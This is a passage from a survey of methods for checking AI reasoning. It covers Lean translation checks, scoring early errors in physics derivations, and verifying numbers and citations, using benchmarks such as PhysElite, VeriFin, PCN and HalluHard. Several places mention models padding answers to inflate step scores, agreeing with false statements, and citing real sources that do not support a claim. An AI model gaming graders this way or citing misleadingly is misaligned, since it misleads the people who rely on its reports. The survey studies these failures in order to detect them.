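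To help students catch unfaithful translations, LeanSide translates the Lean code back into ordinary language and shows the result beside the student's own step. Students recognised 83% of the unfaithful translations, and some found their own mistakes by noticing that the system had corrected them. This check is unavailable during training because there is no student to read the translation.

Automatic remedies exist, but they again rely on a language model's judgment. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a language model score each Lean statement on whether it keeps the same objects, assumptions and direction of inference as the original, and ignores statements that score too low. In VeryTrace, however, a language model's ratings of translations barely differed between correct and wrong final verdicts, averaging 7.7 out of 10 for the correct ones and 7.6 for the wrong ones. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of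 Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) translates the same text several times and treats disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. This can expose a vague sentence, but it will miss a misreading that all the translations share, as FacTool's vote did with code.

VeryTrace tries to prevent the problem earlier. One model call extracts the facts and conditions from the question before a second call sees the answer, so the first call can't leave out a condition just because the answer breaks it. This raised accuracy on the smaller planning problems from 88% to 95% but made almost no difference on CLUTRR.

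### Valid steps and true premises

Even a perfect translation shows only whether a step follows from its premises. If the document in Charlie's case were out of date and the age limit were now 17, all four steps would still pass, because VeriCoT's judge compares the premise with the document, not with current law. A web search could find the new limit, but it couldn't determine whether step 4 follows from the other three or find a page stating whether Charlie qualifies.

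Search is most useful for checking premises from common knowledge. It would quickly refute the claim that every metal denser than lead is liquid. It is the wrong tool for premises given in the question. For example, one ProofWriter question includes the premise that a mouse eats a tiger, and a verifier with a search engine would probably reject that premise and everything inferred from it.

A checker that combines the two tests must therefore track where each premise came from. VeriCoT already records this, so someone could send its common-knowledge premises to a search engine and skip those that come from the question.

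## Science derivations: how much an early error should cost

In a worked physics or engineering answer, later steps use numbers from earlier ones, so one early error can make every later value wrong. A grader has to decide how much that error should lower the score.

Take an invented problem. A 1 kg stone falls 20 m onto sand and sinks in by 5 cm. If gravity is 10 m/s², what average force does the sand exert on it? A model answers in four steps:

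1. The square of the impact speed is gh = 200. (It should be 2gh = 400.)
2. So the stone lands with an energy of ½mv² = 100 J. (It should be 200 J.)
3. The stone's weight does only 0.5 J of work in the sand, less than 1% of that energy, so we can ignore it.
4. So the force is 100/0.05 = 2,000 N. (It should be 4,000 N.)

Only step 1 contains a mistake. Steps 2 and 4 apply the right method to a wrong number. The conclusion of step 3 is true either way, because 0.5 J is less than 1% of both 100 J and 200 J. Here is how three scoring rules treat the answer:

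| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, with each result compared to the correct one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Multiplied score, where a step's credit is multiplied by that of its premises | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit for steps that are correct given the earlier mistake | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

If the only mistake had been in step 4, all three rules would have given 0.75. The third rule, which exam markers call "error carried forward", therefore deducts the same amount for a mistake wherever it occurs. Applying it requires a way to distinguish original errors from inherited ones, which PARC's labels could provide.

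The best rule depends on what the score is for. An engineer who needs the force can't use an answer that is off by a factor of two, so 0.75 is far too high for that purpose. A teacher would learn more from 0.75 than from zero. As a training reward, the multiplied score would treat this solution like one that is wrong at every step, so the model would get no signal that its later steps were sound. Scores under the third rule are easy to inflate, because ten more lines of correct arithmetic would raise this one from 0.75 to 0.93 without changing the answer.

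### Grading each step on the model's own route

*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents 11,586 physics problems, mostly from the training materials of Chinese Olympiad contestants. A language model judge splits each solution into key steps and gives each one 1, 0.5 or 0. A step gets 0.5 if the idea is right but it has a local slip, a missing condition or incomplete execution. The judge follows the tested model's own derivation and doesn't require it to match the reference solution, since a problem may have several valid routes. The final score averages over the steps and over three judges.

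A separate answer score counts only the final result. The table shows both scores for three of the 18 models and for trained student contestants. The student figures use the best of two or three attempts at each problem.

| | Right answers | Step score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 33.7% | 47.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.5% | 20.2 |
| Student contestants | 48.5% | 65.2 |

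Every model's step score was higher than its answer accuracy. The top model also depends on the score, since Grok got more answers right but Claude earned more credit for its steps. This reversal is hard to interpret because Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the three judges.

Human experts graded 800 responses to validate the judges. The judges' average differed from the human score by 0.06 in mechanics and 0.13 in optics, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second expert graded 400 of the same responses, and the two experts' agreement rate was 0.95, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 between pairs of judges. So the step scores are fairly reliable on average, but a difference of two points between models means little.

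The rubric doesn't specify how to score a correct step that starts from a wrong number, and GPT-5.2, the judge in two published examples, scored such steps differently. In the first, a model had to work out the thickness of a transparent film from the spacing of the peaks in a graph. It derived the right formula but misread the spacing, then correctly substituted the wrong value into the formula. GPT-5.2 gave this last step 0.5. In the second, a model calculating the heat absorbed by a gas wrote 27/4 instead of 21/4, then correctly integrated the wrong expression. GPT-5.2 gave the integration step a score of 0.

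Under the error-carried-forward rule, both steps would get full marks, raising the film solution's score from 0.70 to 0.80 and the gas solution's from 0.50 to 0.70. The points lost to an early error in PhysElite therefore depend partly on how the judge interprets the rubric.

### A graph of stages for engineering problems

Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, fix the structure of the answer in advance. (VLMs are vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.) The benchmark has 696 problems from five engineering subjects, including fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The model must write its solution in eight labelled stages:

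- what kind of problem it is
- assumptions
- reading of the diagram
- choice of equations
- reasoning
- algebra
- physical meaning of the result
- final answer

A judge starts each stage at 10 points and deducts 2, 4, 7 or 10 for each error, depending on its severity. The program then scales a stage's score by the average score of its parents, the stages it depends on:

final stage score = raw stage score × (average of the parents' final scores) / 10

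If a stage scores 8 and its two parents score 10 and 4, the parents' average scales it to 8 × 0.7 = 5.6. Multiplying by each parent's score instead would give 3.2, so averaging reduces the penalty when only one of several parents is faulty.

Wasiq and colleagues also left out some arrows between stages whose scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, scores for the physical meaning and the final answer have a correlation of 0.60, but both may be low because of the same bad assumption. An arrow between them would penalize that assumption again.

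Leaving out these arrows only partly solves the problem. The judge deducts 7 points if the final answer is more than 10% off the correct value. The program then scales down the remaining score because an earlier stage was faulty. A single wrong assumption can therefore lower the final-answer score twice, once by making the number wrong and once through the graph.

The choice of graph makes a large difference to the average. These are the scores out of 10 before further deductions for missing stages, unanswered parts, wordiness and impossible results:

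| How stages depend on each other | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No dependence | 7.19 | 5.18 |
| The graph of stages | 5.03 | 3.48 |
| Each stage depends on the one before | 4.29 | 2.93 |

After the further deductions, Gemini's score was 2.87. Wasiq and colleagues don't report plain answer accuracy, but Gemini averaged 5.74 on the final-answer stage before scaling, again lower than the 7.19 average over all stages.

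The reported correlation of 0.975 between the automated scores and human judgement was almost guaranteed to be high, because the nine student graders didn't assign scores of their own. They saw the automated score and rated it on a five-point scale from "much too low" to "much too high", which could move it by at most two points. They chose "about right" for 49% of the ratings, which is more informative than the correlation. They also preferred the graph-based score to a plain average two-thirds of the time, which is some support for penalising early errors more heavily, though from very few people.

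### Multiplying credit along the chain

The strictest rule comes from a benchmark for web research. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mr.LHDR*, wrote 102 questions that each require about 12 intermediate conclusions, linked in a dependency graph. One starts with a photo of an iPhone and leads through its titanium frame to a spy plane and then to a museum that has a simulator of it. A conclusion has a = 1 if the answer states it correctly and a = 0 otherwise. Its credit is

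s = a × (product of the premises' s)

so a conclusion counts only if everything it rests on is also right. Conclusions on an unaffected branch keep their credit.

GPT-5.5 got 43.1% of the final answers right. It scored 73.6% on a plain average of its conclusions and 70.3% with the multiplied score. Multiplying lowered the average by 3 to 9 points for 24 of the 25 systems, which is surprisingly little for chains about ten conclusions deep.

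This is probably because the conclusions are specific facts. A model that mistakes the iPhone for a Samsung probably won't name the right plane or museum, so its later conclusions already have a = 0 and multiplying doesn't lower their scores further. In the stone problem, if a grader compares each number with the correct one, multiplying likewise removes only the credit for step 3. If the grader instead gave credit for correct working, multiplying would lower the score from 0.75 to zero.

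The design would cause two problems in science. An unstated conclusion counts as wrong, so a physicist who skipped an obvious line would lose credit for everything that followed from it. If the judge wrongly rejected one conclusion, everything that followed from it would also lose credit, as with PARC. The judge is a language model, and Guo and colleagues didn't compare its verdicts with human labels.

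### Approximations, conditions and unnecessary steps

All these rules assume that someone can tell whether a step is right. In a science derivation, looking things up is often not enough.

Step 3 of the stone problem is an approximation because it ignores the stone's weight. If the stone sank 2 m into deep mud, its weight would do 20 J of work, a tenth of the true impact energy, and ignoring it would no longer be safe. To check "we can ignore the weight", a verifier has to estimate the neglected quantity for this problem and compare it with the accuracy the question requires. It can't look the claim up on a web page, because the claim isn't true or false in general.

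A similar problem arises when a model applies a correct law where its conditions don't hold. In one engineering solution, a model used Bernoulli's equation, which relates the pressure and speed of a flowing fluid, to calculate a large pressure at the mouth of a nozzle. But the nozzle opened into the air, so the pressure there had to equal that of the atmosphere. Checking the equation against a textbook wouldn't catch this error, because the equation itself is correct. The extractor needs to produce a claim about the case at hand, such as "Bernoulli's equation gives the pressure at this outlet".

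Such errors are common. Xu and colleagues classified 100 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6. In 25, the model chose an unsuitable law or applied one under conditions where it doesn't hold, and in 31 it misunderstood the physical set-up. Only 6 were purely numerical errors, so FacTool's arithmetic check would have found little wrong with most of these answers.

Wasiq and colleagues treat assumptions and the validity of equations as things to check in their own right. The judge must decide whether each assumption is justified and whether it contradicts the problem. These are the right questions, but the worked example in the instructions contains an error. The student wrongly neglects heat loss to the air, while the model verdict criticises an assumption about wall temperature that the student never made.

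Graders can also disagree about how much explanation a solution needs. One PhysElite solution used a standard formula to calculate the entropy change when a hot ball touches a cold one. Both graders accepted the final answer, but GPT-5.2 gave the step 0.5 because the solution hadn't explained the idealised process behind the formula. The human expert gave it 1 because the formula depends only on the initial and final states.

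Conversely, a step can be true but contribute nothing. PhysElite's rubric gives irrelevant steps 0, and Wasiq and colleagues cut the total score by up to half for wordiness. Both penalties require a judgement about the particular solution. For example, the solution above needs the stone's impact speed, but a shorter one sets the energy equal to mgh without using speed.

### Correcting the answer while it is being written

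An early error does less damage if the system catches it before the model builds on it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that checks each claim as the model writes it. If a claim fails, the system keeps the verified claims before it and has the model continue from there. On average, a problem took 2.16 attempts and 53 seconds.

The system's definition is stricter than coherent factuality because each claim must also be true by itself. Read literally, this condition rules out some good reasoning. The √2 proof would fail because it starts from a false supposition. The claim "the rope has no mass" might also fail, because it is false of every real rope, even though it is standard in mechanics problems. Neither definition requires claims to be relevant.

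In practice, the check is looser than the definition. An equation that follows algebraically from earlier ones scores 1, but one that only has consistent units can get 0.7. The stone solution's first step could get 0.7 this way, since gh and 2gh have the same units. Two other checks assess whether a claim follows, and the system takes the highest of the three weighted scores, so a strong score from any one of them is enough.

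Mo and colleagues tested the system on MATH, physics problems with images (PhyX) and two sets of school science questions (ScienceQA and ARC Challenge). Their "validity" metric measures how well the reasoning follows scientific principles.

| Test | Right answers, new system | Right answers, DeepSeek-R1 | Validity, new system | Validity, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhyX | 50.1% | 49.8% | 91.7% | 82.1% |
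| MATH | 48.9% | 71.2% | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| ScienceQA | 82.4% | 81.2% | 93.8% | 87.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 85.3% | 85.1% | 94.1% | 89.7% |

The system was 22 points behind DeepSeek-R1 on MATH and barely ahead on PhyX, although the paper describes it as consistently better than recent reasoning models. The validity gains are larger but hard to interpret. If every claim in a solution were true and followed from the rest, the final answer could be missing but not wrong. A system with 93% validity that fails half the MATH problems must either leave many questions unanswered or still make errors in many of its solutions.

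It is also unclear how much the method contributed. Mo and colleagues name Doubao as the underlying model, yet the baseline without their method has the same scores as GPT-4. The dependency graph may even have lowered performance. On PhyX, a version with step-by-step checking and the science checks but no graph beat the full system on both accuracy (53.1%) and validity (92.1%).

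## Numbers: value, unit, period and rounding

The numbers in a derivation come from the model's own working. Many other answers take theirs from a published source, such as national statistics or company accounts, so a verifier has a record to compare them with. But it has to compare more than the digits. Take the claim that the Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024:

| Part of the claim | In this example | A version with an error in this part |
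|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Growth in GDP, the economy's total output | GDP per person grew by 5.7% |
| What it is measured on | The Philippines | Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% |
| Value | 5.7 | The economy grew by 7.5% |
| Unit | Percent | The economy grew by $5.7 billion |
| Period | 2024 | The economy grew by 5.7% in 2023 |
| Precision | One decimal place | The economy grew by 5.700% |

Four of the six errors leave the figure 5.7 unchanged, so a verifier that only looked for it on a page could miss them.

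Some quantitative claims contain no digits. "Revenue increased," for example, depends on two values from two periods. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) sorts invented figures into three levels by how easy they are to detect, and puts claims like this in the last level. Its detector, which matches patterns in the wording, also flagged faithful paraphrases of the source.

How a verifier should check a number depends on whether the model quoted it or computed it. Apple reported spending $34,550 million on research and development in fiscal 2025. If an answer repeats this figure, a verifier can look it up. If the model has computed a figure, such as a 10% rise in research spending, the verifier has to recompute it from $34,550 million and the previous year's $31,370 million, much as FacTool does with arithmetic.

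An estimate such as "Apple will spend about $38 billion on research next year" can't be checked against a record, so a verifier can only set bounds. If spending grows by 5% to 15%, it will reach between $36.3 billion and $39.7 billion. That range makes $38 billion plausible and $50 billion very unlikely, but it doesn't prove either figure right or wrong.

### Tying a number to a record

In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) describes a way to check quoted numbers just before an application displays them. In the worked example, a user asks for Philippine GDP growth in 2024. The application fetches a record from a World Bank database containing the indicator, country, year, value and an identifier. The language model then writes its answer and wraps the number in a tag that gives the record's identifier.

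Before the answer appears, a short program looks up the record and compares the two values. If they match, the number gets a "verified" mark. If they don't, or if the identifier doesn't exist, the reader sees a warning. A number without a tag is "bare" and appears with no mark. An invented figure can therefore still reach the reader, but only without the "verified" mark.

The application declares in advance what counts as a match. Let v be the number in the answer and v* the number in the record. PCN allows four kinds of rule:

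- **Exact:** v = v*.
- **Rounding:** v and v* round to the same number at a chosen number of decimal places.
- **Alias:** v equals v* after an agreed change of scale, so "5K" matches 5,000.
- **Tolerance:** |v − v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v*|), where δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a margin in proportion to the value. The answer must also include a word such as "about".

The choice of rounding rule can determine the verdict. The paper's introduction cites a model's figure of 6% for Philippine growth as an error because the official figure is 5.7%. A later example counts 6% as correct under a rule that rounds to whole numbers.

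The database actually stores the figure as 5.69201612823412. Applying the rules to four possible answers gives these verdicts. For the last column, assume that each answer includes the word "about":

| Answer | Exact | One decimal place | Whole number | Within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69% | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5.7% | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 6% | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
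| 6.4% | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The exact rule rejects every answer that a person would normally write. In Solatorio's demonstration, for example, the model answered 5.69% and the application displayed a warning. The whole-number rule is too lenient. It accepts 6.4% because it rounds both the answer and the record to 6. Rounding only the record, to the number of decimal places in the answer, would accept the first three answers and reject 6.4%.

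Solatorio suggests that the organisation publishing the data could also publish the rule for what counts as a match. Drug doses might need an exact match, growth rates might allow rounding to one decimal place, and journalism might allow "about" within a set margin.

The paper proves that every marked number matches a record under the declared rule, and that all other numbers stay unmarked. A model can't fake the mark by typing a tick, because the display program decides where marks go. Loosening the rule never removes a mark. These guarantees are useful, though they follow almost directly from the design.

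The rules compare values after converting them to the same unit, but they don't test whether the sentence around the number is about the right country, year or indicator. If a model wrote that Indonesia grew by 5.7% and tagged the number with the Philippine record, the number would still get its mark. A reader could find the mistake only by opening the record's details.

There is little evidence of how well PCN works in practice. Solatorio writes that early experiments achieved "reasonable recall" in getting models to tag their numbers, but gives no figures. The protocol also doesn't yet cover computed numbers such as ratios and totals.

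### Recomputing a figure from company accounts

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks computed numbers as well as quoted ones. It relies on XBRL, a format in which companies attach machine-readable tags to the figures in their filings. The tags identify each figure's accounting concept, period and unit.

One test question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. The researchers removed the total from the income statement, so a model has to work it out. Suppose it answers $62,151 million. VeriFin ignores that answer at first and calculates its own:

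1. A language model reads the question and evidence and writes a plan, which lists the quantity, period, unit, input figures and formula.
2. A program looks for each input among the filing's tagged figures and accepts one only if the concept, period and unit fit. Here it finds 34,550 for research and development and 27,601 for selling, general and administrative costs, both in millions of dollars.
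3. The program looks for a source for the formula. This can be the question, the filing's own list of which lines add up to which totals, a registry of standard financial formulas, or a definition in the filing's text.
4. Z3, the solver that VeriCoT uses, tests whether the model's answer v is consistent with the rest:

x₁ = 34,550, x₂ = 27,601, t = x₁ + x₂, |t − v| ≤ 0.5

The tolerance is half a unit in the last digit the filing reports, which is half a million dollars here. VeriFin returns "Verified" if all the conditions can hold together and "Violated" if they can't. If it can't find an input or a source for the formula, it abstains.

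The invented answers below use Apple's real figures, in millions of dollars:

| How the model got its answer | Answer | Distance from 62,151 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong operand: included the cost of goods sold | 283,111 | 220,960 |
| Wrong period: gave the 2024 total | 57,467 | 4,684 |
| Wrong unit: read millions as thousands | 62.151 | 62,089 |
| Wrong calculation: subtracted one cost from the other | 6,949 | 55,202 |
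| No mistake, but rounded to $62.2 billion | 62,200 | 49 |

The same comparison catches the first four. VeriFin doesn't need to identify the model's mistake, although its report lists the figures and formula that contradict the answer. By the stated rule, it would also reject the last answer, because the tolerance depends on the filing's precision, not the answer's.

### What VeriFin catches and what it declines

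Hall and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions. They built XBRLFiling, which has 600 questions, from the filings of 28 US companies, and took another 67 questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA. VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set.

The table compares four verifiers on answers from one model, Qwen3-30B. The "judge" is a language model that reads the question, evidence and answer. FinDVer also uses a language model and has its own method of finding passages. VerifierFC generates ten verdicts with reasons and picks the one that a trained model ranks highest. "Correct verdicts" excludes questions on which a verifier abstained.

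| Verifier | XBRLFiling: wrong answers accepted | XBRLFiling: correct verdicts | TAT-DQA: wrong answers accepted | TAT-DQA: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 87 | 51.8% | 44 | 74.7% |
| FinDVer | 34 | 76.5% | 23 | 85.1% |
| VerifierFC | 27 | 69.8% | 36 | 75.8% |
| VeriFin | 0 | 89.5% | 0 | 77.3% |

On XBRLFiling, VeriFin also accepted 304 correct answers, while the judge accepted only 166. But this test suits VeriFin unusually well, because the questions come from the same lists of totals it takes formulas from. On TAT-DQA, FinDVer's verdicts were right more often and it never abstained, but it accepted 23 wrong answers.

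VeriFin abstained on at most 2.7% of XBRLFiling questions, but on 20% to 38% of TAT-DQA questions and 18% to 51% of FinanceBench questions, depending on the model. It usually abstained because it couldn't establish a formula, match the evidence to the question or get a usable number from the answer. In several cases the figures were in the filing, but the program couldn't connect them to the right accounting concept.

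VeriFin's perfect record is partly due to abstaining. On TAT-DQA, the judge accepted 31 wrong answers from GPT-5.5. VeriFin accepted none, but the published counts imply that it rejected only 13, so at least 18 of the 80 answers it declined to decide must be wrong. This is still a good outcome if a person checks those 80, but VeriFin did not identify the errors among them itself.

For a strong model, the harm from rejecting correct answers may also outweigh the benefit of catching wrong ones. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 XBRLFiling questions correctly. VeriFin rejected all three wrong answers, along with 37 correct ones.

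Some of the false rejections came from errors in the plan. In one, VeriFin checked a correct answer for fiscal 2025 against figures for 2026. In another, it confused the net value of property and equipment with the gross value and made an unnecessary adjustment for depreciation. As in VeriCoT, Z3 can't detect mistakes in the formulas it receives. A wrong answer could also pass if the planner and the answering model both misread the question, although the tests found no such case.

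### Changing one number in a claim

Most claims that contain numbers don't come with tagged records, so a language model has to read the evidence and decide. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested this by changing the number in true claims but not the evidence. One claim said that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020, and the evidence gave the same figure. Changing the claim's figure to "six percent" makes the correct verdict "false".

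The test used claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real claims from fact-checking organisations. Here is how often each model gave the right verdict:

| Change to a true claim | Example | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B trained on unchanged claims | Qwen3-8B trained on all six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "fell to 3.5%" | 78.1% | 86.4% | 95.8% | 93.2% |
| Different number in words | "fell to thirty-five percent" | 86.1% | 69.6% | 7.4% | 96.3% |
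| Wrong approximation | "50 years" becomes "about 5 years" | 92.7% | 85.1% | 8.6% | 95.7% |
| Wrong range | "30 million" becomes "10–15 million" | 93.4% | 82.4% | 9.5% | 95.8% |
| Opposite sign | "5%" becomes "−5%" | 39.2% | 27.3% | 7.7% | 98.1% |
| Number hidden | "rate of ####" | 17.0% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Random number | "12 points" becomes "47 points" | 90.1% | 87.0% | 12.5% | 99.5% |

Training on ordinary claims made Qwen3-8B much worse at noticing a changed number. Aarnes and Setty explain that the training data contained no plausible claims whose numbers contradicted the evidence, so the model learned to confirm familiar wording. Adding changed claims to the training data fixed this, and even a 0.6-billion-parameter version then beat GPT-5.4 Pro on average.

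GPT-5.4 Pro's average of 74% on changed claims understates its ability. Much of the shortfall comes from claims with the number hidden, which the test counts as false. A claim such as "a rate of ####" is more naturally called uncheckable, but the test allowed only true and false as verdicts. Without these claims, the average would be about 87%. The low score on reversed signs is a clearer failure, though it is based on only 52 claims. GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected about a fifth of the unaltered true claims.

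Aarnes and Setty next tested the models on the VitaminC dataset, which pairs a claim with versions of a Wikipedia sentence from before and after an edit. In these tests, the claim stays the same and the number in the evidence changes. The model trained on all six changes scored 78%, while the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 91%.

It often accepted numbers that were only close to the claimed value. For example, it marked "$24.9 million" as supporting the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". The figures differ by only 0.4%, but $24.9 million is not more than $25 million. A rounding rule like PCN's could lead to the same mistake, since both figures round to $25 million. An extractor therefore has to keep phrases such as "more than" and "at least" with the number, and the verifier has to test the inequality.

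Training on both collections raised accuracy to about 98% on each. All these tests supplied the right evidence, so they don't show how well a system would do if it had to find the evidence itself. They also leave out unit conversions and calculations with dates.

### Finding the evidence as well

In the 2025 edition of CheckThat!, an annual fact-checking contest, teams had to search a large collection of documents for evidence about numerical claims. They then labeled each claim "true", "false" or "conflicting", which means only partly right. The contest ranked teams by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels, so that the rarer labels counted as much as "false".

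*Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of ten English entries scored 59.5 out of 100. It was the only one to beat an earlier baseline, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The same team scored 96.2 in Arabic, which had no "conflicting" label, and 50.3 in Spanish, which had one. V and colleagues conclude that the task is far from solved. The entries used models that are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

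A model can score much lower on new data than on its validation set. In *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) report a macro-F1 of 0.945 on their validation set but 0.42 on the contest's test set. They suspect that their model had fitted patterns specific to the validation data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same base model's score without any training also fell, from 0.61 to 0.40.

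The 0.945 also shows the difference between quoting a number and computing it. A verifier that looks it up will find it in the paper, but the F1 scores for the three labels (0.899, 0.930 and 0.823) average 0.884.

### Splitting claims that contain numbers

In the 2026 contest, teams received several chains of reasoning for each claim and had to rank them and choose a verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports that first splitting each claim into at most two parts lowered the team's macro-F1 in English from 59.0 to 55.8.

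The training method may explain the drop, because each part of a split claim inherited the verdict on the whole claim. For example, one claim in the collection says that unemployment in Ohio is 7.2%, but over 10% if you include people who have stopped looking for work. If only the second figure were wrong, the training data would label the correct first half false as well. Consistent with this, the score fell only for true claims, from 72.4 to 64.7, and rose slightly for the other two labels. The result is therefore stronger evidence against copying verdicts from a claim to its parts than against splitting claims in general.

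Splitting the check into steps while keeping the claim whole has given better results on tables from scientific papers and company accounts. In *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model to plan a series of small tasks. For each task, the model finds the relevant cells, reasons about them and records the result before moving on.

Suppose the claim is that Apple's research spending grew faster than its revenue in fiscal 2025. The model must first match "research spending" to the right row of the income statement. It then finds four cells: 34,550 and 31,370 for research, and 416,161 and 391,035 for revenue. Research spending rose by 10.1% and revenue by 6.4%, so the claim is true. VeriFin works similarly, but it uses a language model for every step, including the arithmetic.

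The training set had only 350 examples. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model before and after training, with GPT-4o reasoning step by step for comparison:

| Subject of the tables | Before training | After training | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 63.0% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Materials science | 59.0% | 75.9% | 85.8% |
| Medicine | 54.1% | 73.3% | 81.5% |
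| Finance | 63.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

These are large gains from so few examples, but the model only matched GPT-4o in finance and trailed it elsewhere. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it also wrote the claims. On an older benchmark, SciTab, the same training raised accuracy only from 58.5% to 59.2%. Some of the small model's gains may therefore come from learning how GPT-4o phrases true and false claims, rather than how to read tables.

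### Correct numbers that mislead

A number can match its record exactly while the sentence around it is wrong. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes models trained on posts about bushfires in New South Wales, Australia. According to the reference answer, 24 people faced charges for allegedly lighting fires deliberately. A model trained on posts with different wording answered that the same 24 people had been "arrested for arson", an error that a check of the count would miss.

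A percentage can also have the wrong denominator. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found an extreme case in a cybersecurity test with 1,000 questions. The model Gemma-4 gave only two answers in a readable format, and both were correct. Dividing by the readable answers gives a score of 100%, while dividing by all the questions gives 0.2%. The arithmetic is right in both cases, so recomputing the percentage wouldn't reveal the problem.

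Aarnes and Setty also leave out unreadable answers, though they disclose this. On Spanish claims with a changed number, they report 73.7% for the untrained Qwen3-8B, but that figure covers only 175 of the 717 claims. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would lower it to 18%.

Comparisons can go wrong when the two numbers measure different things. The two Ohio unemployment rates could both be correct, because they count different people. But comparing Ohio's broader rate with another state's narrower one would make Ohio look worse than it is. Another claim in the CheckThat! collection is that one vaccine safety body recorded 20 times as many adverse reactions as the Australian government's regulator. If the two bodies collected reports under different rules, the ratio would mean little, even with accurate counts.

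A verifier's accuracy can be misleading in a similar way. *Euston* (2026) tests a model trained to stop going along with false mathematical statements. The test contains equal numbers of true and false statements, and the model is 27.5 percentage points more likely to call a false statement false than to call a true one false. If only 1% of the statements were false, about 1.5% of its "false" verdicts would be correct.

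Asking a model to look for misleading statistics isn't enough. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reviewed statistical claims for problems, and all six criticised every valid claim. A warning from such a reviewer is therefore informative only if it identifies a specific fault.

An extractor could make the fault in a percentage easier to find by writing out the count and the denominator. It would rewrite "Gemma-4 scored 100%" as "Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct". The verifier would still need a rule for choosing the denominator, just as VeriFin needs a source for each formula.

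## Research answers checked claim by claim, code checked whole

To check a statement in a research answer against the paper it cites, a verifier must first find and read the paper. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this for three subjects and uses a different check for code. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding.

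Each question starts a three-turn conversation. After each of the tested model's first two answers, a second language model reads the exchange and writes a natural follow-up question. On the three non-coding subjects, the tested model has to cite its sources next to the statements that rely on them.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the opening questions in each of these subjects and checked five randomly chosen claims per answer, for at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model. Taking the same number from every answer keeps long answers from dominating the result. But the benchmark has no recall term, so it doesn't penalize a model for citing only the few things it is likely to get right.

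### Whether the source exists, and whether it supports the claim

A claim here is a statement and its cited source. The extraction prompt for legal questions skips hedges, admissions of uncertainty, and sources that the answer only lists. A statement with no citation never becomes a claim, so it can be false without affecting the score. The prompts for research and medicine are similar.

Each claim must then pass two tests. It passes "reference grounding" if the source exists and the details given for it are right. It passes "content grounding" if the source supports what the answer attributes to it. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

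The benchmark's website gives an example about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper is real and the citation is correct, but according to the paper, SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. FacTool's citation check would have passed this claim, because it tests only whether the paper exists.

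To apply the second test, the judge searches the web repeatedly and reads the full text of the documents it finds, including PDFs. This goes further than SAFE, which relies on search snippets, or ScientistOne, which compares citations with abstracts. One claim was that hypothetical particles called leptoquarks could affect a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected it because the snippets described the cited review only in general terms. The new judge found the relevant passage in the review and accepted the claim.

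### What web search fixed

The table shows two models' results on research questions, with and without web search. The last column is the second column minus the first, leaving the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Failed either test | Real source, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
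| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Fan and colleagues report the content test separately, and Opus's unsupported rate on it fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Those figures overlap heavily with the first column. In the published legal prompt, a claim whose source fails the first test automatically fails the second, since nobody can confirm what a missing paper contains.

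Once the overlap is removed, the two models look quite different. Search helped Opus with both problems. For GPT-5.2, it eliminated most of the bad references but barely changed the share of real sources cited for content they don't support. A checker that tested only whether sources exist would have given GPT-5.2 with search a failure rate of 6.4% and missed seven-eighths of its failures.

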